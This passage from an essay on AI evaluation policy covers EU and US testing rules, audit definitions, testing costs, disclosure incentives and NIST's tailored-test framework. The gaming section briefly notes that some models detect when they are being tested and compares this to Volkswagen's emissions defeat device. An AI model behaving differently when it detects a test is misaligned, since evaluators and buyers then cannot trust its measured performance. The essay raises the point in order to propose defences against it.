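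These rules could greatly improve safety tests without making published scores more comparable. Fitting the prompts and tools to each model is the right way to find out how dangerous it could be, but it produces figures like those in the right-hand column of the prompt example. Developers also send their full reports to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public, so the Office may be able to compare models in ways that customers cannot.

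The United States has relied on voluntary arrangements, some of which are not public. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the most advanced models, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it had not released the text. Unpublished rules may help the officials and companies that have a copy, but other evaluators cannot follow them, and readers cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one.

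On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and adds that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

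The word "audit" can mean several things. An auditor could confirm that a company has secure servers and a working approval process without rerunning any benchmarks. Such an audit may prevent accidents, but it would not verify the scores in the launch announcement.

CAISI runs its own tests and makes voluntary agreements with developers. It concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of rival countries, and has assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2. NIST also asks the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so a buyer in another country might reasonably want a second evaluator's opinion on how American and Chinese models compare.

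### Cost, gaming and weak incentives

The cost of independently testing every release depends on the kind of test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or only a few dollars per result. Their estimate excludes agent tests, repeated runs and human grading, any of which would raise it greatly. If each run cost $20,000, as Kapoor and colleagues expected for one web-browsing benchmark, running ten tests in both a standard scaffold and the developer's own would cost $400,000 per model, which a leading developer could easily afford but a university group could not.

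Shared records would lower costs, since researchers could reuse a documented result instead of paying to produce it again. Evaluators could also run fewer items or attempts, though they would then detect only larger differences. The international network considers it an open question whether these cheaper versions are good practice. Reporting an accurate margin of error largely answers that question, because a cheap test with a wide interval is less misleading than an expensive test reported without one.

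A fixed standard can also go out of date or become a target. Artificial Analysis keeps having to replace the tests in its index, and a committee that needed a year to approve each change would be certifying scores on saturated benchmarks. Standardising the reporting and letting the tests change would avoid this. Evaluators would number each version of a test and run a few older models on every new version, so that readers could see how much the new test had shifted scores.

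Gaming is harder to prevent. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI developer could train a model for a standard test without intending to deceive, and some models can already detect when someone is testing them. Keeping test items secret and replacing them regularly makes preparation harder. Evaluators can also check a sample of ordinary use, the equivalent of a road test. If a model does much better on the official test than in that sample, evaluators need to explain the official score.

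Some developers will object that uniform conditions hide what their models can do, and the CORE-Bench results give this objection some support. Reporting both a standard score and a best score would answer most of it, at roughly twice the cost. The best score would need a published limit on computing, or the developer with the largest budget could raise its score by spending more. Disclosing the scaffold with every score, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose, would help with both kinds of score.

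Developers may see no reason to take part, because high scores attract customers and investors, and vague methods make high scores easier to produce. The May 2026 proposal relies on one company accepting outside testing first. That company could present itself as more transparent than its rivals and draw attention to their refusals.

Economists have a version of this argument. Suppose three developers have models that would score 90, 80 and 70 in an independent test, and buyers assume that any unpublished score equals the average of all the unpublished scores. That average is 80 at first, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining two is 75, so the developer with 80 publishes as well, and buyers can then infer that the last model would score 70.

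The argument fails if buyers don't notice that a developer hasn't published results, or don't count it against the developer. That seems to be common, since developers that publish few safety benchmark results have continued to sell their models. A company would also hesitate to go first if its rivals could keep publishing their own flattering scores.

Large customers could push developers into independent testing more quickly than public opinion could. If governments and big companies refused to sign contracts without independent test results, developers that didn't take part would lose sales. Many of these buyers already run their own tests on every model they consider, so a shared auditor could save them money. But they would have to agree on which results to ask for, and a bank and a hospital may want different ones.

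### Shared tests and tailored ones

NIST argues that tests should differ between users because people use AI in too many ways for one fixed approach to suit them all. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), released in August 2026 and open for comment until 6 October, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The assessment is called a "TEVV-Athlon", after sporting contests with several events, and each event or tool in it produces data about something the organisation wants to measure.

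Hiring shows why the purpose matters. The network points out that one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out weak ones. Suppose two models screen 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are strong:

| | Applicants selected | Strong ones among them | Strong applicants found | Share of selection that is strong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
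| Model A | 180 | 90 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 60% | 86% | 95% |

An employer with plenty of time for interviews should prefer A, which misses only 10 strong applicants, while one that can interview only a few people should prefer B. A leaderboard based on correct decisions would put B first, which is the wrong ranking for the first employer. Standardisation would not fix this, because the two employers want different things.

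Good tailored tests are slow and expensive to write, and a small company may manage only 50 items, too few to distinguish between two similar models. Results from one organisation's test are also weak evidence of how a model would do on another's. A seller could design a tailored test around its product's strengths, which would bring back the selective reporting that common tests are supposed to prevent.

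Shared tests work best for narrowing dozens of models down to a few, and tailored tests work best for choosing among those few. NIST's programmes follow both approaches, and its AITE tests are meant to provide what Defense One (2026) calls a "universal rubric" for models' capabilities. Organisations that use different tests could still describe them in a common format. For example, a hospital that privately tested a note-taking model could record the kind of notes it used, the scoring rule and the margin of error. A second hospital could then judge whether its own notes were similar enough to rely on the result or whether it had to run its own test.
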